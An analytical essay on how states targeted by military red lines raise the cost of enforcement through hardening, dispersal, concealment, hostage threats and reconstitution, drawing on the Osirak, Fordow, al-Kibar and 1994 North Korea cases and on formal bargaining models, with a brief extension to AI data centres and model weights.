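# When targets raise the cost of enforcing a red line

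## How a target can make a threat more expensive to carry out

Governments sometimes threaten to use force if a rival takes a particular step, such as enriching uranium beyond a certain level. The rival can often make such a threat more expensive to carry out. Two air raids on nuclear sites, 44 years apart, give an idea of how much more expensive.

On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building above ground at al-Tuwaitha. *Osirak Redux?* (Raas and Long, 2006) reports that eight F-16 fighters dropped sixteen unguided 2,000-pound bombs, that at least eight hit the containment dome, and that every aircraft returned. In June 2025 the United States attacked Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain, an estimated 300 feet down (Michigan Public, *Pentagon chief*, 2025). American bombers dropped twelve 30,000-pound bombs on two of its ventilation shafts (DefenseScoop,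 2025). These were GBU-57s, the largest US conventional weapons for deeply buried targets. Many air forces own bombs like those used at Osirak, but the American B-2 is the only aircraft that carries the GBU-57.

### Red lines and the cost of enforcing them

A state draws a red line when it declares a limit and threatens, explicitly or implicitly, to respond if the limit is crossed, usually with force. *Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, divides red lines by purpose. A deterrent line is meant to preserve the status quo, and the state may hold it for years. A compellent line demands a change and usually comes with a deadline. A deterrent line can become more expensive to enforce because the target has an indefinite period in which to dig defenses.

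Enforcement cost is everything the declaring state expects to lose by carrying out its threat: aircraft and crews, damage from retaliation, harm to allies, and the effort of striking again if the first attack is not enough. It also includes preparation. The U.S. Department of Defense's *'Historically Successful' Strike on Iranian Nuclear Site* (2025) reports that two American specialists who began studying Fordow in 2009 realised that the United States had no weapon able to reach it, and that hundreds of test shots followed.

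The word "expects" matters in that definition because leaders base their decisions on forecasts, which can be wrong. After the Fordow raid, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, where about 44 US soldiers and a number of Qatari crews met them with Patriot interceptors. An official who had foreseen one salvo at one defended base would have expected far less harm from the raid than one who had feared a regional war.

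A countermeasure is anything the target does that makes enforcement more difficult or damaging for its rival, or less likely to succeed. Not every way of evading a red line is a countermeasure. The political scientists Altman and Miller study how states seeking nuclear weapons exploit the weak points of a particular red line, advancing their programmes while limiting the punishment. A red line against building a bomb, for instance, leaves room to enrich uranium, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) permits for peaceful purposes. A state that stops just short of the line denies its rival an occasion to strike without making a strike any more difficult or damaging, though it may use the time to build countermeasures.

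Suppose that one raid costs the enforcer *c*, works with probability *p*, and delays the programme by *d* years when it works. The expected cost of each year of delay is then *c* / (*p* × *d*). If a raid costs 10 units and has a 90% chance of causing a five-year delay, each year costs about 2.2 units. If the chance falls to 50% and the delay to two years, each year costs 10 units, even though the raid itself costs the same. This estimate is crude because it assumes that a second raid would cost no more than the first, when in practice the enforcer has lost surprise. The target can raise the cost of each year of delay in three ways. It can lower *p* by protecting, spreading or hiding its sites, raise *c* by threatening retaliation, and shorten *d* by preparing to rebuild.

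### Four ways to raise the cost

A target can make a strike on its known sites less likely to succeed by hardening or dispersing them. It can also hide what the enforcer must hit, threaten retaliation, or prepare to rebuild quickly. Hardening means protecting a site with rock, concrete, air defence or security, and Iran's Fordow site is the clearest example. Hardening need not take years. According to Michigan Public, Iran placed cement caps over Fordow's ventilation shafts a few days before the American raid.

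Dispersal, spreading an activity over many sites so that no single strike can stop it, also lowers the attacker's odds of success. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying any one site and must destroy them all, its chance of complete success is about 73% with three sites and 35% with ten. Iran appears to have drawn this lesson from Osirak. In 2006, Raas and Long described its nuclear complex as large, concealed and spread across the country, with too many sites for Israel to attack. They then cut the list to three, because they considered obtaining nuclear material the hardest part of making a bomb: the uranium conversion plant at Esfahan, the enrichment plant at Natanz, and the heavy-water plant and planned plutonium-producing reactors at Arak. Mines and laboratories elsewhere added little protection so long as the essential work passed through a few places. Counting every site can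 therefore badly overstate dispersal, and it is more useful to count the sites that could take over an essential step.

A state may hide what the enforcer must hit instead of hardening it. Syria did so in the 2000s with a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert. According to the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), it covered the building with thin curtain walls and a false roof so that the outline no longer resembled that of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, which used similar technology. A canyon and an earth mound blocked the view from the ground. American analysts had satellite images of the building but could not tell what it was until they obtained photographs of the interior in spring 2007. The site had no visible guards and no anti-aircraft missiles nearby, as Oleson (2019) notes in *The Destruction of Al Kibar*, presumably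 because either would have drawn attention.

Israel destroyed the reactor that September. This kind of concealment can fail all at once. A strike is close to impossible until the enforcer finds the site, but afterwards it may be nearly as easy as the raid on Osirak.

There is some dispute over how much hiding a site matters compared with burying it. *Osirak Redux?* (2007), Raas and Long's later version of the Israeli assessment, argued that precision weapons could reliably reach hard and deeply buried targets, so the main limit on a strike was knowledge of where the sites were. Fordow supports the point about location but not the one about burial. Iran did not declare the plant until September 2009, and it was not among the three targets in the 2006 paper. But finding it did not give the United States a way to destroy it, so burial was a separate obstacle.

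A hostage threat is the ability to answer a strike by harming something the enforcer values, as North Korea can with artillery in range of Seoul. Even if the strike succeeds, the retaliation may do the enforcer too much harm to make it worthwhile. The enforcer can reduce this risk somewhat by making it less necessary for the target to retaliate. After the al-Kibar raid, the U.S. government kept quiet in public for about seven months. A senior official explained in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* that publicity would have put Syria under great pressure to hit back.

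The last method is to prepare for reconstitution, the rebuilding of a capability after an attack. *Why Iran's Nuclear Program Cannot Be Dismantled from the Air*, a June 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes how Iran learned to make centrifuge parts it had once bought abroad, archived its designs, and spread its trained staff across ministries, military firms and universities. Osirak, according to the article, had no supporting infrastructure. The article concludes that no air campaign could end Iran's programme. Surviving skills alone don't establish that, since a state able to rebuild may choose not to, but they do directly affect how long a strike can delay the programme.

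*The Osirak Fallacy* argues that no evidence shows the Osirak raid delayed Iraq's weapons programme, and that the raid may have accelerated it. If so, the cause was more a stronger wish for a bomb after the raid than any spare capacity Iraq had set aside. *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (Silverstone 2016) reports that Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, had similar concerns about Iran. He thought an attack would set Iran back by no more than one to two years, and warned President Bush in 2007 that it would guarantee an Iranian decision to build nuclear weapons. The short delay reflects what Iran had already put in place, but the attack itself would harden Iran's resolve, so that resolve is not a countermeasure, even if it adds to the attacker's eventual burden.

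### Costs that the target did not create

Many threats are costly to carry out for reasons that have little to do with the target. Voters may be tired of war, or allies may object. When the Israeli cabinet debated Osirak, some ministers argued that an attack would alienate both the United States and Europe, a cost Iraq had done nothing to create. There are also legal costs. Robinson and colleagues point out that international law allows force in self-defence against an armed attack, while many red lines concern weapons development well short of one. A state that strikes anyway may find it harder to win cooperation later, and may draw the condemnation that would otherwise have fallen on its rival. These costs are not always independent of the target, because a government that puts a weapons plant in or near a city has chosen to add to the legal and moral cost of bombing it.

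Germany's debate over attacking France in 1875 shows why the costs a target creates should be separated from those that third parties impose. Germany had declared no red line, but its generals were watching a rival grow stronger. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, estimated that a French army reform would soon add 144,000 soldiers. He calculated that 100,000 more Germans would die in a war in 1877 than in one fought soon, and he urged an immediate attack. The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, refused. In Silverstone's account, he was concerned about the reaction of the other powers, since Britain had already begun to explore an alliance with Russia to contain Germany. Someone who saw only that Germany held back might have credited the French reform, but the reform was an argument for striking quickly, and it was the expected reaction of third parties that stopped the attack.

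### Dating the line and the countermeasure

To claim that a target eroded a threat, one has to know when the declaring state drew its line, when the countermeasure appeared, and whether the countermeasure led the enforcer to give up, wait, or use different means.

A countermeasure that predates the red line poses a different problem from one added later. When the countermeasure came first, the threat was costly to carry out from the start, and the government that made it knew this or could have known. If that government later fails to act, it may have been bluffing or may have misjudged the cost, but its rival did not weaken the threat. The remedy also differs. An enforcer whose costs are rising can try to act sooner or develop a better weapon, while one that faced a prohibitive cost on the first day would have done better to draw another line, or none. Mixed cases are common, and in those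 only the later addition counts as erosion. If a state already has guns in range of an enemy city when the line is drawn and then doubles their number, only the new guns have weakened the threat.

Fordow shows how hard the dating can be. In a letter to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, Iran cited the "augmentation of the threats of military attacks" and said it had wanted a backup in case someone bombed Natanz. The letter, quoted in the IAEA's report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), said work on the plant began in the second half of 2007. The inspectors had satellite images of construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Brannan (2009), in *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, found no sign of renewed work on 10 June 2006 and plenty by mid-June 2007, so construction began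 between those dates, slightly earlier than Iran said. The earlier tunnels may have had another purpose, and photographs can't show when Iran decided to put centrifuges inside.

Whether Iran built its mountain plant at Fordow in response to a red line also depends on which line is meant. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, drew his on a chart at the United Nations in 2012, three years after Iran had disclosed Fordow, so the plant came before that line. It does look like a response to the looser threats of the mid-2000s, and Iran described it that way in its letter, though it had an obvious interest in presenting a secret plant as a defensive precaution. The IAEA wrote that the plant's purpose and chronology needed further clarification.

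Different evidence suits different parts of the test. Public speeches usually show when a red line was drawn, and satellite images show when digging took place. The best sources on the enforcer's decision are declassified minutes, which record the reasons officials gave at the time, and memoirs, which record the reasons they wanted to be remembered for. Simulations of an attack can estimate a range of casualties, but the range is only as reliable as the assumptions about weapons, warning and shelter. A formal model can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises, for example that a rising cost should make an enforcer strike earlier, but it can't show how large the cost is in an actual dispute.

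### Compute, data centres and model weights

Similar questions arise over threats to stop a rival's work on artificial intelligence (AI), but discussing them requires a few more terms. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI models. Much of it is in data centres, large buildings that hold specialised chips and the power and cooling systems they need. A training run is the computation that produces a model. For a leading system, the main run can use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. It produces model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which can be copied like any file.

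A data centre above ground is exposed much as Osirak was. Model weights, unlike enriched uranium, can easily be copied, and a copy stored elsewhere survives the destruction of the data centre. Developers can also disperse the training itself by running it on chips at several sites linked by a network, which is known as distributed training. Engineers can measure how much a training run slows down when its chips are far apart, and building records show how long a new site takes to build. Figures like these put an upper limit on how fast an AI project could disperse or harden. Whether a government would accept the expense, and whether its rival would then hold back, are political questions that engineering data cannot settle.

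## What formal models predict when the cost of a strike rises with time

A strike harms both sides, since the target loses its plant and the enforcer bears the costs of the attack and whatever follows. If both governments can see that a strike will cost more next year, they have good reason to look for an agreement now. Political scientists use formal models of war to try to explain why such agreements fail. When the balance between the two sides is shifting, their main explanation is the commitment problem.

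### The commitment problem

A target that is exposed today but will be well protected in a few years may offer to give up something valuable if the enforcer holds off. Once its plant is under a mountain, though, the target can go back on the offer, and no court can enforce the deal. The enforcer foresees this and may prefer to attack while an attack still works. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) states this reasoning as an inequality.

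In the model, a target (state 1) and an enforcer (state 2) divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, forever. Both value the next period's benefit at a fraction δ of the same benefit today, so the whole stream is worth *B* = 1/(1 − δ). *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) are the payoffs that the target and the enforcer can each secure by fighting at time *t*. Fighting destroys part of the stream, so these two payoffs add up to less than *B*.

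To avoid an attack at time *t*, the target can hand over everything it has today, which is worth 1. It can't credibly promise the whole of the future as well, because from the next period on it can secure *M*₁(*t* + 1) by fighting and will never settle for less. Its best credible offer is therefore 1 + δ[*B* − *M*₁(*t* + 1)]. If the enforcer can get more than that by fighting now, no deal will hold. Since 1 + δ*B* equals *B*, rearranging gives Powell's condition for war:

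δ*M*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

The left side is how much the target's payoff from fighting grows over one period, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. War follows when the growth is larger than the saving.

The condition becomes simpler if the target would win a war with probability *p* now and *p* + Δ from the next period on, and if fighting destroys a share *d* of the stream. (In this section *d* is a share of value, not a delay in years.) When both sides are patient, so that δ is close to 1, the enforcer attacks if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war destroys a tenth of the value, the enforcer attacks to prevent a shift of more than about 11 percentage points. If it destroys a fifth, the shift must exceed 25 points. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough, which helps explain why a hostage threat can be an effective countermeasure.

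The speed of the shift matters too. When *d* is 0.1, a shift of 40 points in one year easily meets the condition, but the same shift spread over eight years doesn't meet it in any year, because the target can compensate the enforcer for each small step. Powell finds the same pattern in bargaining over strategic territory. Concessions that strengthen the other side a little at a time need not lead to war, but giving up a mountain pass or a river line can.

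### An illustrative example

Powell holds *d* fixed, but a target that buries its plant and aims guns at a city changes both a strike's chance of success and its cost. Both change in the following example, which uses invented numbers. Stopping the programme is worth 100 to the enforcer. On the day the enforcer draws its red line, a strike has a 0.8 chance of success and costs 30. As the target digs in and arms itself, the chance of success falls by 0.1 and the cost rises by 10 each year. After *t* years the net value of a strike is 100 × (0.8 − 0.1*t*) − (30 + 10*t*), or 50 − 20*t*.

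| Years after the line | Chance of success | Cost of a strike | Net value | Net value if the chance falls twice as fast | Net value if better weapons hold the chance at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 50 | 10 | −10 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 60 | −10 | −40 | 20 |

The threat lapses after two and a half years, when the net value reaches zero. After that, the enforcer would lose by carrying it out, and a target that knows this has no reason to fear it. If the target hardens twice as fast, the threat lasts 20 months.

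Better weapons help only for a limited time. A heavier bomb that adds 0.2 to the chance of success keeps the threat credible for one extra year. Even weapons that cancel all of the target's hardening keep it credible for only five years, because they do not reduce retaliation. The enforcer also has to keep buying them. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that military preparations cost money whatever happens but also improve the odds in a fight, so they can create a commitment that did not exist before and undo the opponent's. In that model, the odds depend on the ratio between the two sides' efforts. If the target doubles its effort, the enforcer must double its own to keep the same odds.

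Powell shows that a state may prefer war if deterring a rival indefinitely costs more than trying to eliminate it. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

The falling numbers in the table don't determine what the enforcer will do. It could strike at once, bargain while its threat is still worth something, forbid the digging itself, or let the threat lapse. The case for striking at once is weaker if the problem might go away by itself. Suppose that each year there is some chance that the programme ends without a strike, perhaps because the government falls, which gives the enforcer the full 100, and that the target can't finish its weapon in the meantime. On the first day, waiting a year is better than striking if that chance is above about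 29%. The threshold falls to 22% a year later and 10% a year after that, because the enforcer has less and less to lose by waiting. An enforcer that waits once will therefore find it easier to justify waiting again, and the threat can lapse without anyone having decided to drop it.

### Striking before one is sure

A country can become stronger because its economy grows faster than its neighbour's, whether or not it means to threaten anyone, or because its government chooses to make a military investment, such as building a plant inside a mountain. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from such military investments. The investment takes time to pay off, so an enforcer that sees it clearly can strike first. The target knows this and doesn't invest. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, concludes that the commitment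 problem never causes a war over a fully visible build-up, since the threat of war deters the build-up in advance.

A red line deters only if the enforcer would rather fight than live with the result of its being crossed. Debs and Monteiro's *Online Appendix* (2013) states the conditions formally. Let *w*<sub>T</sub>(0) and *w*<sub>T</sub>(1) be the target's payoff from war without and with the new capability, *w*<sub>D</sub>(0) the enforcer's payoff from war before the shift, *k* the cost of the investment, and δ the discount factor, with the whole prize worth 1. The target's gain from arming is δ[*w*<sub>T</sub>(1) − *w*<sub>T</sub>(0)]. If this gain is no larger than *k*, the target has no reason to build. If it is no larger than 1 − *w*<sub>T</sub>(0) − *w*<sub>D</sub>(0), the value a preventive war would destroy, the enforcer has no reason to fight and the target can build openly. A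 state that already has a strong hostage threat may be in that position from the start, so a target would do well to acquire its means of retaliation before it begins the forbidden programme.

Kocher applies the argument to China and expects that the United States can deter a Chinese bid for a global navy, because warships are easy to see and take decades to build. This reasoning seems incomplete, because Washington would also have to prefer war with a nuclear-armed state to accepting a larger Chinese fleet.

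When the enforcer can't reliably detect work on a capability, the target may build it and hope to finish before being stopped. Suppose the finished capability is worth 40 to the target and building it costs 10. If the enforcer would catch and stop the work more than three times in four, the target's expected gain is less than 10, so it doesn't build. With poorer surveillance, the target sometimes builds, and the enforcer sometimes strikes a state that isn't building. Debs and Monteiro call such a strike a mistaken war and count the 2003 invasion of Iraq as one.

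Others dispute the example. In a guest post on the blog Duck of Minerva, William Spaniel argued that Iraq opened up to inspectors once 100,000 American troops had arrived in Kuwait, and that Washington ignored the change. Debs and Monteiro replied that the inspectors' reports remained ambiguous, and that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 American officials doubted they would detect a later attempt in time. David Lake's objection, on the same blog, seems more damaging. He argued that everyone in the administration, and nearly everyone outside it, was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, and that Saddam Hussein kept the matter unclear partly to deter Iran and a possible revolt at home. If Lake is right, the enforcer was mistakenly certain that Iraq was developing the weapons, rather than unsure about it.

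In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe model how an enforcer's suspicions build up. The target's weapons programme has an early stage and an advanced stage. In each period, an early programme becomes advanced with probability ε, an advanced one produces a weapon with probability λ, and the enforcer learns the programme's stage with probability σ. The enforcer attacks if it learns that the programme is advanced, or if too many periods pass without news.

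Suppose that a period is a year, ε is 0.3 and λ is 0.1. By their formula, an enforcer that hears nothing should put the chance that the programme is advanced at 28% after one year, 47% after two and 60% after three. In the example above, a strike after two years is still worth 10, but the programme is more likely than not to be at the early stage. After three years the programme is probably advanced, but a strike is no longer worthwhile. If a successful strike is worth 100 only against an advanced programme, striking on suspicion alone is never worthwhile, and the enforcer would need proof within two and a half years.

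Suspicion doesn't always keep growing. If ε is 0.1 and λ is 0.3, it levels off at about 26%, because an advanced programme would probably have produced a weapon by then. An enforcer that strikes only when suspicion exceeds 50% would therefore never strike.

A high cost of war and a rising one can have opposite effects on when an enforcer attacks. Bas and Coe find that an enforcer waits longer when war would cost more, because delay postpones the cost, and attacks sooner when it faces a larger shift in power. Their model holds the cost of war constant. If the cost instead rises with time, each year of delay adds to it, which is a reason to attack sooner. A target that builds up a hostage threat makes the cost both high and rising, so the net effect on timing depends on the size of each effect. Bas and Coe's data give some support to the general tendency to wait until the target seems close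 to success. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that attacks occurred in about 6% of cases where intelligence put success less than four years away and in 1.9% of the others.

Better intelligence can raise or lower the chance that the target eventually gets a weapon, depending on when the enforcer attacks. With the first pair of numbers, suppose the enforcer's chance of getting news each year rises from 50% to 90%. If it attacks after a single year without news, the target's chance of getting a weapon rises from about 5% to 8%, because every reassuring report gives the target another try. If it attacks only on proof, the target's chance falls from 18% to 11%. Bas and Coe note that sabotage and other ways of slowing a programme can also backfire, by encouraging the enforcer to wait. In their model the target uses the extra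 time only to work on the weapon, but an actual target could also use it to move its facilities underground.

### Settling early

Those results assume that the two sides have no deal, but Spaniel argues in the guest post that one is often available. The enforcer can offer the target roughly what it would get once armed, minus the cost of arming. If a weapon would bring the target 40 and cost 15 to build, a concession worth slightly more than 25 leaves the target better off without it. Inspections help even if inspectors miss things, because they rule out the cheapest places to build. If inspections raise the cost to 30, a concession worth slightly more than 10 is enough. The deal fails when the required concession would leave the enforcer with less than it could get by fighting. Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, a teaching page on the same work, concludes that explaining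 proliferation requires explaining why the bargaining broke down.

When the cost of a strike rises with time, the target gains by stalling and the enforcer gains by settling early. In the illustrative example, a strike on the first day is worth 50 to the enforcer, so it will reject any deal worth less to it than that. Two years later a strike is worth only 10, so it should accept any deal worth more. An early settlement is of little use, though, if the target keeps digging, because after two and a half years it could break the agreement and the enforcer would no longer find it worthwhile to strike. The agreement would have to freeze the countermeasures along with the programme they protect.

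Talks also deprive the enforcer of the advantage of surprise. Powell treats this as a commitment problem too, since a state that decides to bargain gives its opponent the chance to act first. Suppose attacking first adds *f* to a side's chance of winning, being attacked first subtracts the same amount, and war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize's value. If 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*, at least one side will prefer to attack, however the prize is divided. When war destroys a tenth of the value, an *f* of 6 percentage points is enough to meet this condition.

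A threat can also become more credible with time, which can lead the target to build weapons early. In *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, Spaniel (2019) considers an enforcer that can't credibly threaten war today but will be able to later. If it could never credibly threaten war, the two sides could agree on lasting concessions to the target in return for not building weapons. But once its threat becomes credible, the enforcer can deter the target without concessions, so it has no reason to continue them. The target foresees this and builds weapons before the threat becomes credible. Spaniel's example is the Soviet Union, which tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949. The United States was too exhausted by the Second World War to attack, and Moscow expected that to change.

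The same reasoning applies when a target has buried its plant and the enforcer is developing a bomb that can reach it. If the enforcer announces that the bomb will be ready in five years, the target has five years to finish. Keeping the bomb secret avoids that problem, but then it doesn't deter anyone.

### Drawing the line at the digging

If hardening is weakening an enforcer's threat, the enforcer might forbid the hardening itself, drawing the red line at a tunnel or an air-defence battery instead of a bomb. Ehud Barak, as Israel's defence minister, reasoned similarly when he warned of a "zone of immunity", the point after which Iran's programme would be too well protected for an Israeli strike. Debs and Monteiro's argument supports such a line. Excavation is often visible from space, and a strike is easier when digging begins than after it is finished, so the threat is more likely to work.

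This threat is hard to make credible, however. In the example, a year of countermeasures costs the enforcer 20, and even the least costly strike costs 30, so the enforcer would never attack merely to punish a year's digging. It would attack only if the strike also had a good chance of ending the programme, and in that case it already had a reason to strike and the digging would only provide the occasion. The target can also dig a little at a time, so that no single month's work seems enough to justify a war. The tunnel may also be innocent, since even a state with a purely civilian plant might want a protected backup, which is how Iran described Fordow.

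Visible digging is a serious risk for the target because it can provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. The enforcer loses nothing by waiting until the digging starts, but then it knows that a strike worth 50 today will be worth 30 next year. The site is also most vulnerable at that point, since the enforcer knows where it is and the rock does not yet protect it. If Debs and Monteiro are right, a government that expected such an attack would not dig in plain view, so one that does has either concluded that its rival won't strike or misjudged it. Hiding the work avoids the problem for as long as the secret holds, which is consistent with Syria's decision to leave its reactor at al-Kibar without visible guards or missiles.

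### What the models leave out

The basic versions of these models treat war as final. In Powell's model, the winner takes the whole stream of benefits, and in Bas and Coe's, an attack ends the contest over the programme. Air strikes on nuclear sites have usually only delayed the programme. In the example, if a successful strike brings a delay worth 40 rather than a permanent end worth 100, its net value on the first day is only 2, and the threat lapses in about seven weeks.

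The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker, although Powell has a separate model in which a ruling faction may choose war because victory would help it stay in power, even when a settlement would be better for the country as a whole. This is more likely when the odds of winning are good and the faction would lose a lot if it fell from power. By the same logic, a leader who expects a failed raid to end his career might hold back from a strike that the table shows as worthwhile.

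The models leave out allies, since each has only two states. One can add an ally's losses to the enforcer's costs, but this ignores the ally's own judgments and decisions. A government whose capital is within range of the target's guns may refuse to let the enforcer use its bases, make a separate arrangement with the target, or estimate the damage quite differently from the enforcer.

Finally, the enforcers in Powell's and in Bas and Coe's models know what a war would cost them, even when they don't know how far a programme has advanced. Actual governments have to guess that cost. If the enforcer in the example overestimates the cost of retaliation by 20, it will give up after a year and a half instead of two and a half. Creating that false impression therefore helps the target as much as another year of digging and arming would.

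## The record of the 1994 decision not to strike North Korea

In the spring of 1994 the Clinton administration had to guess what the consequences of attacking North Korea would be. The Pentagon considered how to destroy the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of the capital, Pyongyang, but the United States negotiated instead. North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul, the South Korean capital. Most of that threat existed before the red line did, although the episode looks like a case in which a threat to hostages stopped a red line from being enforced.

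The complex itself was an easy target. Brookings' *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004), a chapter from a history of the crisis, reports that an American satellite photographed the foundations of a 5-megawatt reactor there in 1980. The reactor started up in the mid-1980s, and each load of fuel could yield about 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about five warheads. North Korea also built a reprocessing plant, six storeys high and about as long as two football fields, to separate plutonium chemically from used fuel.

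### A limit without a stated penalty

The first Bush administration objected to a North Korean bomb but did not threaten force. *Engaging North Korea* (Wampler, 2017) describes a 1991 briefing book in which Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, advised South Korean and Japanese leaders against considering "military measures", because such talk could endanger diplomacy. A 1992 memorandum reproduced in *The United States and the North Korea Nuclear Threat* (Wampler, 2019) called nuclear weapons in North Korean hands "intolerable". At that stage, officials had mostly diplomatic and economic penalties in mind. If North Korea kept working on weapons, it could not expect normal relations with the United States and might face sanctions.

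The dispute became a crisis in early 1993. Berry (1995), in *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, recounts that IAEA inspectors suspected North Korea had separated more plutonium than the few grams it admitted. They asked to see two sites they believed held nuclear waste. North Korea replied that the sites were military warehouses, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT, which no member had done before.

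President Clinton set two different limits that year. In July, visiting the border between the Koreas, he said it was pointless for North Korea to develop nuclear weapons, because using them would mean the end of the country. That was a threat against using a bomb, but on 7 November he went further and said on the television programme *Meet the Press* that North Korea could not be allowed to develop one. This is the best date for the red line, though he didn't say what would happen if North Korea crossed it.

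On 7 December 1993, President Clinton privately told Kim Young-sam, the South Korean president, that if inspections did not resume very soon the United States would return to the UN Security Council to seek sanctions, "with all the dangers that entails", according to call records released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026). The new defence secretary, William Perry, was more explicit about force when he met his South Korean counterpart, Rhee Byong Tae, in April 1994. "We will not initiate war," he said, according to a cable published by the National Security Archive (2014), though he added that the allies should not invite one by being weak. Perry may not have counted a raid on a reactor as starting a war, or he may have been reassuring a nervous ally. Either way, two months before the decision, the United States had set a limit but had not publicly committed itself to a strike.

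It was also unclear whether North Korea had already crossed the line. Berry reports that in 1993 Lawrence Eagleburger, a former secretary of state, told Congress he believed North Korea had at least one weapon. James Woolsey, the director of the CIA, thought the country had enough plutonium for one but had not built it. In practice, the United States was trying to stop North Korea from going beyond one or two bombs.

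### The choice in June

In March 1994 North Korea blocked a full inspection. In May it began replacing the reactor's fuel and refused to let inspectors take measurements of the used rods that would have helped them work out how much plutonium it had already made. The rods also contained enough plutonium for several more weapons. Once North Korea had moved and reprocessed them, bombing the reactor would no longer deprive it of that plutonium.

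The administration considered destroying the reactor with a cruise missile, according to The Week's *Pentagon documents reveal how America once planned for a nuclear war*. Lee (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Program Summoned by the Iran War*, recalls that it was also seeking sanctions and considering sending 10,000 more troops to South Korea. The US ambassador in Seoul, James Laney, had his grandchildren taken home.

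In *Military Options in Korea's End Game* (May 1994), Cushman, a retired American general who had commanded troops near the North Korean border, proposed hitting Yongbyon and similar sites simultaneously with stealth aircraft and cruise missiles. He thought the Gulf War had shown that the United States could do this. His main worry was that North Korea would invade the South, either after the strike or because it saw one coming, so he wanted reinforcements in place first. But he also listed their arrival among the moments when North Korea might decide to attack, so trying to make a war less damaging could have started it.

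On 16 June, while Clinton and his advisers were meeting at the White House to discuss sanctions and reinforcements, former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that he had talked to Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, who was willing to freeze the programme and let the inspectors stay. By 22 June Clinton could tell Kim Young-sam that North Korea had promised not to refuel the reactor or reprocess the used fuel while talks continued. In October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium facilities in return for two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material.

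### What the casualty estimate measured

The best-known figures from the crisis are an estimate that a full war on the peninsula would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. The journalist Don Oberdorfer published them in his history *The Two Koreas*. They count the dead and wounded, including those from ground fighting, but leave out civilians, so they are not an estimate of what would happen if North Korea shelled Seoul.

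Accounts of the crisis often confuse military casualties in a war with civilian deaths from a bombardment. Lee writes that the Clinton administration expected at least 500,000 deaths if North Korea struck Seoul and other cities. That may be a garbled version of the estimate for a three-month war, which was 52,000 and 490,000 military casualties, or 542,000 in total.

The figures are for a full war, which a strike might not have caused, so the expected toll of a strike depended on how likely war was. If officials thought the chance of a full war was 50%, the expected toll would have been 271,000 military casualties. At 10% it would have been about 54,000. Even the lower figure is a very high toll for destroying one reactor, but the estimate varied greatly with officials' judgment of how Kim Il Sung would respond, which war games could not provide.

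Cushman also thought that even a short war would cause tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of civilian casualties between the border and the outskirts of Seoul. This was one experienced officer's estimate, and he did not explain how he reached it.

### When the threat to Seoul appeared

Seoul was in danger long before Clinton drew his red line. When Cushman commanded the forces defending the western half of the border in 1976–78, the city lay about 25 miles from the front, and a third of South Korea's people and industry were in or around it. He worried that North Korea could invade, quickly seize or surround the capital, and then offer to negotiate, expecting that Americans would not want a long war. After a series of war games, he told the Joint Chiefs of Staff in April 1977 that the allies could probably not keep the enemy out of Seoul if President Carter withdrew the American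 division stationed near the border, and that doing so would be very difficult even with the division.

Fear of retaliation already made small strikes look unattractive in 1969, 25 years before the decision on Yongbyon. That year North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, an EC-121, and the United States did not retaliate. Reviewing the episode later that year, Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, said the main lesson was that any action had to "preclude a counter blow". According to the minutes that Wampler reproduces, Kissinger expected President Nixon either to do nothing in a similar crisis or to choose one of the most extreme options.

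By 1994 the invasion force had grown. Cushman described an army of a million men, largely mechanised and deployed for attack, with more than twice as many tanks and artillery pieces as the South. Much of it was underground, which made preparations for an attack difficult to detect. In December 1993 the chief of staff of the US Air Force said publicly that he could not tell whether the allies would stop the army before it reached Seoul. At talks between the two Koreas in March 1994, North Korea's chief delegate warned that a war would turn Seoul into "a sea of fire".

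The long-range artillery is harder to date. The main evidence is *Statement of General Thomas A. Schwartz* (Schwartz, 2000), which the commander of US forces in Korea gave to a Senate committee on 7 March. Schwartz said North Korea had more than 12,000 artillery pieces and rocket launchers, including 500 long-range systems deployed "over the past decade", which threatened all of Seoul from their positions near the border. The often-quoted figure of 500,000 rounds an hour comes from the same testimony, but it refers to the whole artillery force firing at allied defences, and the long-range systems were about 4% of that force.

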